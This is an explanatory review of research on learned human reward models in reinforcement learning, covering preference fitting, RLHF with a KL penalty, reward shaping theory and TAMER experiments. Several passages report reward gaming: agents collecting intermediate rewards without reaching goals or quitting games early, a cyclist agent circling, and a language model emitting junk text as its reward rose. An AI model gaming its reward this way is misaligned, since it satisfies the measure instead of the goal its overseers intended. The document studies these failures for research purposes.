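# Do learned models of human reward improve reinforcement learning?

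## What is combined with what, and what counts as an improvement

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. These numbers usually come from a rule that a programmer wrote in advance, but they can also come from people. A person judges samples of the agent's behaviour, a second program learns to predict those judgements, and the predictions feed into the agent's training. Researchers first tried this on small problems such as getting a simulated car up a hill, and developers now use it to make language models more helpful.

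Researchers use human feedback partly because a good reward rule is hard to write. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot, whose reward is hard to specify. It also cites agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. The other reason is to speed up learning, since agents can learn slowly even from a perfectly accurate programmed reward. Whether a learned model of people's judgements produces better behaviour depends a good deal on what researchers compare it with, and those baselines have been quite different.

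### A robot and its task reward

Suppose a robot has to cross a warehouse to a charging dock. At every time step it senses its position, picks a direction and moves. Its policy is the rule that turns a position into a move. In current systems the rule is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible move; in a language model, the policy assigns a probability to each possible next word. The task reward is the programmed score, here minus one for every time step until the robot docks. The return is the total reward over a whole run, so a run of 20 steps has a return of −20, which is higher than the −60 for a run of 60 steps. Many definitions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

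A reward of −1 per step is correct but gives little information. A wrong turn earns the same −1 as a right one, so the robot can tell them apart only by how long the run lasts. Many algorithms therefore estimate an action value, written Q(s, a), which is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from there on. At a junction where the dock is 15 steps away by the left aisle and 40 by the right, the two action values are −15 and −40, although the immediate reward is −1 either way. Learning those values takes many runs.

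A supervisor watching the robot could see at once that the right aisle is a mistake. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, describe human judgements as rich in information but flawed, and the task reward as poor in information but flawless. In their experiments, the task reward is flawless by definition because it determines which behaviour is optimal. But a warehouse owner may also care about scraped shelves, which the step count doesn't measure. The true objective is what the owner really wants, and the task reward may match it or only approximate it.

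### Fitting the model to ratings and to comparisons

A human reward model, or reward model for short, takes a behaviour as input and outputs the numerical score it predicts a person would give. The simplest data for fitting one are ratings, where a supervisor presses a button for approval or disapproval, or marks each move from 0 to 4. Regression then adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. If three supervisors give the same left turn a 4, a 4 and a 3, the best single prediction is the mean, 3.67. The model is useful because it also scores turns that nobody rated, based on their similarity to rated turns.

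However, ratings are coarse, so two runs can both deserve a 3 even when one is plainly better. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both five-point ratings and direct comparisons for the same pairs of language-model answers. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. A preference comparison, the judgement that one of two behaviours is better, captures such differences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) also found that people could give comparisons more easily than scores in some domains.

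Comparisons contain no numbers, so fitting a model to them takes an assumption about how hidden scores produce visible choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two behaviours. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%; a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. For a stretch of behaviour with many steps, Christiano and colleagues add up the steps' scores and put the totals into the formula.

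Training fits the model to people's choices by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice they made. If the model scores A 1 point above B, a person who picks A adds 0.31 to this loss and a person who picks B adds 1.31. Training adjusts the parameters to make the observed choices more probable. If supervisors prefer the left-aisle route to the right-aisle route in 73 out of 100 comparisons, the fitted gap ends up near 1, and if they prefer it in 90, the gap ends up near 2.2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this procedure is logistic regression on score differences. For language models, builders commonly start from an existing model and attach a small final layer that outputs a single number, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

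Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, and the scores have no natural zero. The choice of zero can still change what a robot learns. Suppose supervisors compare clips of equal length and the fitted model gives −1 to a useful step and −2 to a useless one. Adding 3 to both gives +2 and +1, which fits the comparisons just as well, but a robot trained on these positive scores would do best by never reaching the dock. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their scores to a mean of zero, which fixes the zero by convention rather than evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons kept out of the fitting, by whether its probabilities match observed frequencies, and by the behaviour that results from training on it, but not by its raw scores.

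The formula also implies that a person almost never errs when the gap is large, but real people press the wrong button at some steady rate. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance of a random answer, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

### Three roles for the model

Once designers have fitted a model of human reward, they can add its predictions to the task reward. If the model predicts H(s, a) for a move, the robot receives R(s, a) + β·H(s, a) at each step, where R is the task reward and β is a weight. An approved turn might then earn −1 + 0.5 instead of −1. A permanent addition can change which policy is best, so Knox and Stone multiplied β by 0.98 after every run, which leaves about 13% of its initial value after 100 runs.

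A second option is to replace the task reward with the learned model. Christiano and colleagues trained agents for video games and simulated robots this way, using the game's own score only for grading. Kaufmann and colleagues limit their survey to this arrangement, in which human feedback is the only source of truth about the goal. Language models are normally trained this way because nobody can program a reliable score for, say, the quality of a summary. Errors in the reward model are also more serious in this arrangement, since training has no other signal to correct them.

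The model can also guide which actions the robot tries, without changing the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) describes two ways to do this. In action biasing, the robot picks the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) + β·H(s, a), but learns Q from the task reward alone. In control sharing, it takes the action the model rates highest with some probability and otherwise chooses for itself. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) analyses a method close to action biasing. If the weight on the advice falls to zero before learning ends, a robot that would have found the optimal policy without advice still converges to it. Bad advice then slows learning but does not make the final policy worse.

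The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) classifies methods more finely, by whether advice enters through the reward, the action values, the policy or individual decisions. For the evidence on reward models, the important distinction is whether the model changes the agent's goal or only how the agent reaches it.

### The RLHF pipeline and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method when a learned reward model replaces a programmed reward. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. They began with a model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries. They sampled pairs of summaries, paid people to pick the better one in each pair, and fitted a reward model to the choices using the Bradley-Terry formula. They then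 used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train the policy, which is the language model that writes the summaries, to score well on the reward model. The policy receives one score for each whole summary rather than a score for each word. The steps can then be repeated with new comparisons of the trained policy's summaries.

A language model can produce any string of text, while the reward model has learned from judgements on a tiny fraction of them. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of the starting model:

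R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)]

Here x is the post, y is the summary, and π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y when given x. The penalty is 2.3β for a summary that training has made ten times as likely as it was at the start, and zero for one whose probability has not changed. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the log term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives the penalty its name. Stiennon and colleagues use it to keep the policy from collapsing onto a few stock outputs and to keep its summaries similar to the text the reward model was trained on. OpenAI's earlier paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) also used the penalty.

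*Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) describes the kind of drift the penalty is meant to limit. In early runs the policy learned to produce empty lines, random characters and half-finished words, and its reward rose while its divergence from the starting model increased sharply. This is an extreme case of over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a higher reward-model score still means a better result on the true objective. The strength of the penalty is therefore part of the method being tested, and if a study changes both the reward model and β, it is hard to tell which of them made the difference.

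### Four meanings of "improves"

The claim that a reward model improves reinforcement learning can refer to any of four comparisons:

- (a) The reward model plus the task reward, against the task reward alone. This measures what people's judgements add to a score that the programmers already have.
- (b) The reward model plus reinforcement learning, against acting on the model directly. The robot that acts directly takes whichever move has the highest predicted human score. A language model can do something similar by drafting several answers and keeping the one that scores highest.
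- (c) The reward model plus reinforcement learning, against the same feedback used without a reward model. A direct preference method such as DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the policy itself on the comparisons, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.
- (d) A reward model built from one kind of feedback, against a reward model built from another, with the same training afterwards.

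The robot example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the quickest route takes 20 steps through a narrow gap between shelves, but a supervisor who rates single moves favours a wide corridor that takes 30. A supervisor who compares two whole runs sees that the gap is quicker and prefers it. In the invented numbers below, human feedback loses influence over time wherever the robot also has the task reward.

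| What the robot learns from | Steps to dock, 10th run | Steps to dock, 1,000th run |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 150 | 20 |
| Model of ratings, acted on directly | 30 | 30 |
| Task reward plus model of ratings | 30 | 20 |
| Task reward plus the same ratings, no model | 30 | 20 |
| Task reward plus model of route comparisons | 20 | 20 |

Adding the model of ratings to the task reward makes the robot learn much faster than the task reward alone, but its final route is the same. The combination is no better than acting on the model directly early in training, but it saves ten steps by the end. It does no better than using the same ratings without a model, so the improvement came from the supervisor's feedback and the model was unnecessary. Route comparisons work better than ratings, but only early in training.

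The comparisons so far measure improvement by step count. Suppose instead that the robot scrapes a shelf on every third trip through the gap, so the owner prefers the corridor. On this true objective, the robot that acts only on the model of ratings ends up with the best route. The two robots that combined the task reward with ratings were using the corridor by the tenth run, but left it as the supervisor's influence faded, even though the supervisor who gave the ratings was right. The supervisor who compared whole runs preferred the gap, and so steered the robot towards the worse route.

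Published studies do not always fit the four comparisons. Christiano and colleagues compared agents trained on the reward model alone with agents trained on the real task reward, and aimed to do nearly as well, not better. A narrow loss counts as a success for them because the method is meant for tasks that have no programmed reward. The main baselines of Stiennon and colleagues were models that had imitated human summaries but had never learned from human comparisons of summaries. A win over them shows that the human comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning help in combination, but not how much each contributes. The Icelandic study comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward model, since it used the same preference pairs for DPO and RLHF.

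Ratings and comparisons are hard to evaluate against each other because they usually come from different collections of text. Wang and colleagues had both for the same answers. They tested their reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model scores the better of two answers higher. A model fitted to helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, a plain Bradley-Terry model 91.5, and a Bradley-Terry model that gave more weight to strong preferences 92.7. Training the ratings model further on the weighted comparisons raised its score to 93.7, which suggests that the two kinds of data carry partly different information. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the contrast over a range of starting models and found that the ratings models did better by a large margin. However, the two datasets did not match exactly, because the comparison data left out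 pairs that annotators could not tell apart. Both contrasts were between the reward models themselves, not between policies trained on them.

Faster learning and a better final policy also need separate measurements. Knox and Stone measured the first by cumulative reward over the whole training run and the second by reward in the last few episodes. They separated the two because TAMER, their method of training an agent on button presses alone, learned quickly but then often levelled off below ordinary reinforcement learning. In 2010 they counted a combination as successful if it beat both the learner alone and the model alone on either measure. In 2012 they counted it as a full success only if it beat both on both measures.

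Which measure deserves more weight depends on how serious mistakes are during training. For a physical robot, every bad run takes time and may damage something, so learning faster is useful even when the final route is the same. It matters much less in a simulation where bad runs are quick and harmless. The length of the experiment can also determine which kind of gain appears. In the warehouse trial, human feedback led the robot to the same policy sooner. If the trial had stopped after the tenth run, the feedback would have seemed to produce a far better policy, because the robot with the task reward alone was still taking 150 steps.

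## What theory says about when a learned reward helps

In the warehouse example, the supervisor's ratings made the robot learn sooner, but they left its final route unchanged only because the designers faded them out. Several theorems describe when an extra or substitute reward changes the best policy, and how quickly training reaches a good one. Most of them concern learners far simpler than a language model, and their conclusions may not hold where their assumptions fail.

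### Adding a reward without changing the goal

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing which policy is best. Their method, potential-based shaping, starts from a potential φ(s), a number that the designer assigns to each state s. When the robot moves from s to s′, it receives the task reward plus

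F(s, s′) = γ·φ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over three moves, through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] = γ³φ(s₃) − φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel, as in any telescoping sum. If the run ends at s₃ and the end state has a potential of zero, the total is −φ(s₀) for every route from s₀, so the ranking of those routes doesn't change. In a run that never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to zero.

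*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives the full proof, which uses action values instead of routes. Subtracting φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the optimal action values shows that shaping turns Q*(s, a) into Q*(s, a) − φ(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action remains the best. The same identity holds for any policy's values, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions. Without discounting, it also assumes that every run eventually ends in a state with zero potential.

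An arbitrary bonus has no such protection. Suppose a designer rewards the robot with 1 for every step in a particular loop of aisles, and 10 for docking. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so the best policy is to circle and never dock. This happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, quoted by Klassen, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal without penalising it for driving away. The cyclist drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

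In Klassen's simplified version, every move gives a reward of −1, and every move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back gives a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent can gain reward by going back and forth. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each forward move, moving back subtracts 3. The total is then 2 − 4 = −2, the same as with no bonus.

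Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make the best policy worse in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result to all changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

Any potential is safe, but some speed up learning more than others. The ideal choice is the optimal value V*(s), the return from state s under the best policy. For the robot, this is minus the number of steps to the dock. At the junction, the dock is 15 steps away by the left aisle and 40 by the right. If the aisles are too narrow to turn round in and there is no discounting, a step to the left earns −1 + (−14 + 15) = 0 and a step to the right earns −1 + (−39 + 15) = −25, so the robot can tell the two apart after a single step.

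Nobody knows V* before solving the task, but a rough estimate of it can still serve as a potential. In one of the grid worlds that Klassen describes, a move succeeds 80% of the time, so the estimate is the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose action values start from the potential. A good potential therefore improves the learner's first guess, and a bad one adds errors that further learning has to correct.

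Designers could use a human reward model as a potential by having it score states and rewarding the robot for changes in the score. The model's prediction for each move generally does not have the required form, so adding it directly to the task reward requires another safeguard, such as fading it out over time, as Knox and Stone do.

But the guarantee covers only the task reward. If that reward counts steps but not scraped shelves, potential-based shaping helps the robot learn the same shelf-scraping route sooner. Human feedback has to change which policy is best to correct a mistaken goal, and potential-based shaping cannot do that.

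### Whether people judge the reward or the decision

The usual way of fitting a reward model assumes that a person compares two clips by adding up the reward earned in each, a sum called the partial return. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) consider this assumption flawed because it ignores where a clip begins and ends. Suppose the robot starts 10 steps from the dock. In one clip it takes two steps towards the dock, and in the other two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the formula predicts a 50–50 split, although nearly anyone would prefer the first.

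They propose that people judge regret, meaning how much return the robot lost by not acting optimally. When the outcome of every move is certain, the regret of a clip is

V*(start) − [rewards in the clip + V*(end)]

The clip towards the dock has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. The clip away from it has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4, which counts the two wasted steps and the two needed to undo them. With a difference of 4, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 98% of people prefer the first clip.

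If two clips begin in the same state and both run to the end of the task, the two theories make the same predictions (again assuming deterministic outcomes). The dispute therefore matters much more for short clips, which Christiano and colleagues used, than for comparisons of whole runs.

Knox and colleagues prove that a learner with unlimited preferences based on regret can recover a reward function that has the same optimal policies as the true one. Partial return does not guarantee this when people never choose inconsistently, when runs can differ in length, or when each clip is a single step. They also collected people's preferences between clips of behavior in a grid world. Regret predicted these preferences better than partial return did, and the rewards learned using regret tended to produce better policies.

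However, the regret theory requires evaluators to recognise good decisions, which is harder in an unfamiliar field. The general version also assumes that they judge the decision and not the luck that followed, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or interface design can influence which they choose. For instance, an evaluator who gives feedback in hindsight already knows whether the ticket won.

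Developers may fit the usual model and treat its output as a reward even when people judge regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the output then approximates the optimal advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is the return from a move minus the return from the best move. At the junction, the advantage is 0 for the left aisle and −25 for the right.

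Shaping with the ideal potential produced these same numbers, so using an exact advantage function as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged and makes them easier to learn. In 100 small simulated environments, a standard learning algorithm learned faster with an advantage function fitted to 100,000 artificial preferences than with the true reward. This may explain why the usual method works well even though its assumptions about human judgement are doubtful.

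An advantage should nevertheless be used differently from a reward. A reward describes one step, so the robot has to add up many of them to find out where a move leads. Because an advantage already includes the later consequences, the robot can simply take the move with the highest advantage in its current state. If the advantage is exact, further reinforcement learning uses computation and trial runs without improving the robot's choices.

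Adding up learned scores can also magnify errors. Where the robot can turn round freely, a step towards the dock has an exact advantage of 0 and a step away has −2, so any loop averages −1 per step. But scores fitted to comparisons have an arbitrary zero, so a model could score every move 1.1 too high. The moves within each state are still ranked correctly, so a robot that takes the best-scoring move still docks, but one that maximizes the discounted sum of scores prefers to circle. Circling forever averages 0.1 per step, which adds up to about 10 at a discount factor of 0.99, while docking from one step away scores only 1.1.

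Knox and colleagues compared the two uses in 1,080 simulated runs across 90 small grid worlds. Performance differed in 75 of them. A loop with a positive total score makes a robot that adds up scores avoid ending the task, so they predicted the winner from whether any such loop existed. The prediction was right in 73 of the 75. Adding clips that continue past the end of a task with zero reward moved the best score in each state closer to zero but did not remove the problem. All the preferences were artificial and followed the regret model, so the results depend on the assumption that people judge regret, which the study did not test.

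Ratings have the same problem in a simpler form. A supervisor who rates each sensible step 3 out of 4 gives a 30-step route 90 points and a 20-step route 60. Adding up the ratings therefore favours the longer route, even if every rating was fair. Knox and Stone's action biasing and control sharing avoid this because they use the ratings to compare moves and never add them to the return.

Language model training mostly avoids it as well, because each whole answer gets a single score and there is nothing to add up within one exchange. A conversation has many exchanges, though, and developers have usually trained on each answer as if nothing followed it. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but makes sense if it is an advantage, which already reflects the answer's effect on the rest of the conversation. To optimise whole conversations by summing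 the scores, a developer would need to know whether the scoring model had learned a reward or an advantage.

### Why a low prediction error can still give a bad policy

Even when people judge exactly what the designers want, the reward model learns from a limited set of examples. Its average error measures how well it predicts judgements on those examples. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy, which changes the behaviours the model has to score.

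*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting model produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. If we complete the example by setting that feature to 1 for the third output and 0 for the others, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst output scores highest.

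Ordinary testing would hardly reveal this. If a tester draws pairs of different outputs from the starting model, the reward model ranks 92% of them correctly, because the third output seldom appears. Training with a KL penalty of weight β leads towards a policy that produces each output in proportion to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Applying that formula gives these results:

| Strength of the KL penalty | Probability of the third output | Average reward-model score | Average true quality |
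|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

With a strong penalty, the reward model improves the policy. As the penalty weakens, the reward-model score keeps rising while true quality falls below its starting level. The reward model and its test accuracy are the same in every row.

Theorists describe the problem in terms of coverage, or how well the examples used for fitting represent the behaviour of the policies that matter. In the last row, the third output is 43 times as common as it was in the data, so an error on it counts 43 times as much. For training with a KL penalty, *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves an upper bound on regret, which here means the shortfall compared with training on the true reward. The bound depends on the variance of the reward model's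 error on the examples chosen for labelling, and on a coverage factor that grows when the trained policy, the ideal policy or the policies between them often produce outputs that are rare in those examples. The variance is bounded as long as the rewards are, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large.

A low error does guarantee a good policy if it holds on every possible output. If the reward model is wrong by at most ε on each output, it can overrate the policy it scores highest by at most ε and underrate the best policy by at most ε, so the true reward of the chosen policy is at most 2ε below the best. A language model has too many possible outputs to check them all, and a low average error guarantees a good policy only if coverage is also good.

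The KL penalty helps here because it limits how much more likely an output can become. Under the formula, if the scores span a range of 1, no output can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was at the start. This limit is about 2.7 at β = 1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so a weak penalty gives little protection in the worst case.

Better fitting cannot remove the difficulty entirely. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a lower bound on regret for learners that work from a fixed dataset. For a given limit on coverage, every such learner has regret on some problems from both the limited amount of data and the mismatch between the true reward and the functions available to represent it. This is a worst-case result, so a particular task may be much easier.

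The alternative is to collect labels where they are needed. *How to post-train on a surrogate* chooses its examples to keep the coverage factor low, and repeated rounds of RLHF also add examples of the trained policy's own behaviour. The 2026 statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the textbook of the same title) still lists the question of when optimising a learned reward is safe among the field's most important open problems.

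### Accuracy and the speed of training

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still be a poor basis for training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to low reward variance, which means that the model gives similar scores to the answers the policy tends to produce.

Suppose a policy gives each of two answers with probability 0.5. A softmax policy stores an adjustable number, or logit, for each answer and turns the logits into probabilities. Policy-gradient training, the family of algorithms that includes PPO, raises or lowers each logit at a rate of

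probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

Two reward models can both rank a pair of answers correctly but train the policy at different speeds. If one model scores the better answer 0.51 and the worse one 0.49, the better answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. If the other scores them 1 and 0, the rate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is 50 times as fast.

With two answers, a developer could multiply the first model's scores by 50. The problem is harder to remove if there is a third answer that is the worst of the three and has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The first model scores it −1 and so ranks all three correctly. The second scores it 0.5, above a better answer, and so gets one of the three pairs wrong. The rates for the best answer are still about 0.005 with the first model and 0.25 with the second. Both models now use a wide range of scores, but nearly all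 of the first model's range separates the worst answer, which almost never appears, from the other two.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this bound rises tenfold. The result covers policies that write text word by word, as language models do, and applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than with an almost completely inaccurate one, and that the starting policy can determine which of two reward models works better. These two results are for a simpler policy with a separate logit for every answer. All three results assume exact gradients and very small training steps, whereas real training estimates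 gradients from samples.

None of this makes accuracy harmful. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. How the reward model is used also matters. When a language model drafts several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, only the ranking counts, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used scores from ArmoRM, a high-quality reward model, as the true reward in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true reward's scores while keeping their ranking, which gave it perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.111. The other five had variances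 between 0.314 and 0.630, and accuracies between 59% and 66% on the policy's own answers.

The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from very few reward models, one of which was deliberately designed to be accurate but raise the true reward slowly, so the negative correlation for accuracy is weak evidence about reward models in general.

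For the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward, which had a variance of only 0.256. With longer training, gains from the learned models levelled off sooner than gains from the true reward and sometimes reversed. Researchers who stopped training early could therefore choose a reward model that would do worse than the alternative after more training.

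Razin and colleagues also tried four public reward models with several starting policies and found that the best reward model varied with the policy. The model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and those gains did not carry over to the true reward.

Some training algorithms reduce the effect of low reward variance. GRPO, a common one, samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the two-answer example, rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 become +1 and −1, as do rewards of 1 and 0, so the fiftyfold difference disappears. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions the division speeds up learning from verifiable rewards. In the paper's experiments on mathematical problems,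 the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion its results were not statistically distinguishable from those of the alternatives.

A learned reward is noisier than a verifiable one, and dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges the noise along with the signal. If two answers' true rewards differ by 0.02 but the reward model's errors are typically 0.05, rescaling mostly trains the policy on the errors. Normalisation therefore helps with a compressed reward scale only if the reward model has learned to tell the answers apart. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates, which rises as reward variance falls. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved results with a Bradley-Terry reward model.

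### When an error in the reward does no harm

According to the coverage results, an error on a rare answer can do serious harm, yet such an error made almost no difference in the three-answer example. Much of this difference comes from the length of training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that errors on sufficiently improbable answers have a negligible effect over a limited period of training, but the answers must be exponentially rarer as that period grows. In the example with the irrelevant feature, the misjudged output began at 2%, and the table showed the result of training to the optimum.

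Shang and colleagues also identify reward model errors that help. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. By the formula for logits, the best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre answer's at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284. The mediocre answer soon dominates, and the policy then hardly ever tries the best one. If the reward model mistakenly scores the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer's logit rises. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large when the best answer is rare enough initially. The proof assumes that learning about one answer has no effect on similar answers. If the best and mediocre answers are similar, the mediocre one may not delay learning the best one.

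Rewarding partial progress can help or hurt. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. When one was much easier for the model at the start, a reward of 0.5 for each instruction followed could teach it only the easier one, while a reward only for following both could teach it both. In other cases both rewards worked well, and sometimes the partial reward succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

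The theory also led to accuracy measures that ignore errors unlikely to do harm. In tests with four language models and 13 reward models, these measures usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4.

### What theory leaves to experiment

These theorems assume several facts that only experiments can establish, including what people are judging when they give feedback. They could use the same button press to judge the last step, the quality of a decision or the eventual outcome, and each calls for a different use of the model. The evidence that people judge by regret comes from a grid world, where they can see the best route more easily than they could see the best answer to a legal question.

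Another factor is how far training moves a real policy from the data. Coverage bounds allow for the worst case, and calculating the actual loss would require the true reward, which the designers don't have. Researchers can instead collect fresh human judgements at several points in training to measure the result and find out when the gains end.

The theorems also offer little guidance on whether developers need a separate reward model. A direct preference method could learn from the same comparisons. Some researchers argue that a reward model has the advantage because judging an answer is easier than writing one, but how much easier depends on the task.

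## Control experiments that add a human reward model to a task reward

Games and simulated control problems are the simplest test of these ideas because performance has an exact score and researchers can train the same agent with and without human feedback as often as they like. Many of the experiments build on TAMER, a method that learns from human approval alone. Its inventors later combined it with a task reward.

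### Learning from approval alone

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, tested TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve of its behaviour and another to disapprove. After each press, the program adjusts the reward model to bring its prediction closer to the feedback, fitting a regression one example at a time. The agent then greedily chooses the action with the highest predicted approval. It has no separate mechanism for trying new actions, but if the trainer keeps disapproving of one action, the predicted approval for that action falls until another action's is higher.

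In fast tasks, the program also has to work out which action a key press refers to. In mountain car, a standard test problem, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build enough momentum to reach the top of a hill. The car acts about every 0.15 seconds, but people need at least 0.2 seconds to react. Knox and Stone assumed that each press referred to a moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. If the press comes at the end of a step, that step gets no credit, the step before it gets 25%, and the two steps before that get 37.5% each.

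Nineteen people each used TAMER to train mountain-car agents in three sessions of 20 episodes, or attempts at the task. The first session was for practice. Knox and Stone compared the results with Sarsa(λ), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that estimates action values from the task reward, here −1 per step. The TAMER agents stayed ahead of a version of Sarsa(λ) tuned for the first three episodes, but a version tuned for 20 episodes caught up with them after the fifth episode. The agents of the five best trainers stayed ahead of both versions, while those of the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 episodes.

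The contrast was greater in Tetris, where nine people trained agents. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 66 lines, while Knox and Stone's own Sarsa agent reached only about 30 after hundreds of games. But other researchers' programs, which searched directly for good policies, cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game after thousands of games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

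Knox and Stone attribute TAMER's fast start to the richer information in human feedback, and its lower peak performance to trainers making mistakes, getting bored and often having low standards. They therefore expected a learner that also had the task reward to start as quickly as TAMER and finish with a better policy.

### Eight ways to combine the signals

In 2010, Knox and Stone tested eight ways of adding a finished reward model to Sarsa on mountain car. They used models from two of the 19 trainers, one ranked near the middle and the other ranked best. They trained each agent for 500 episodes and repeated every condition at least 30 times.

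| Role of the reward model | Total reward compared with Sarsa alone |
|---|---|
| Extra reward, with a fading weight | Higher with both trainers' models |
| Extra input to the action-value estimate | Lower with both |
| Starting point for the action values | No consistent gain |
| Permanent addition to the action values | Higher with both |
| Extra action that follows the model's advice | Higher with the best model, much worse with the typical one |
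| Addition to the action values during choice only, with a fading weight | Highest of all with both |
| Control of some choices, with a fading probability | Second highest with both |
| Potential for each state | Little change |
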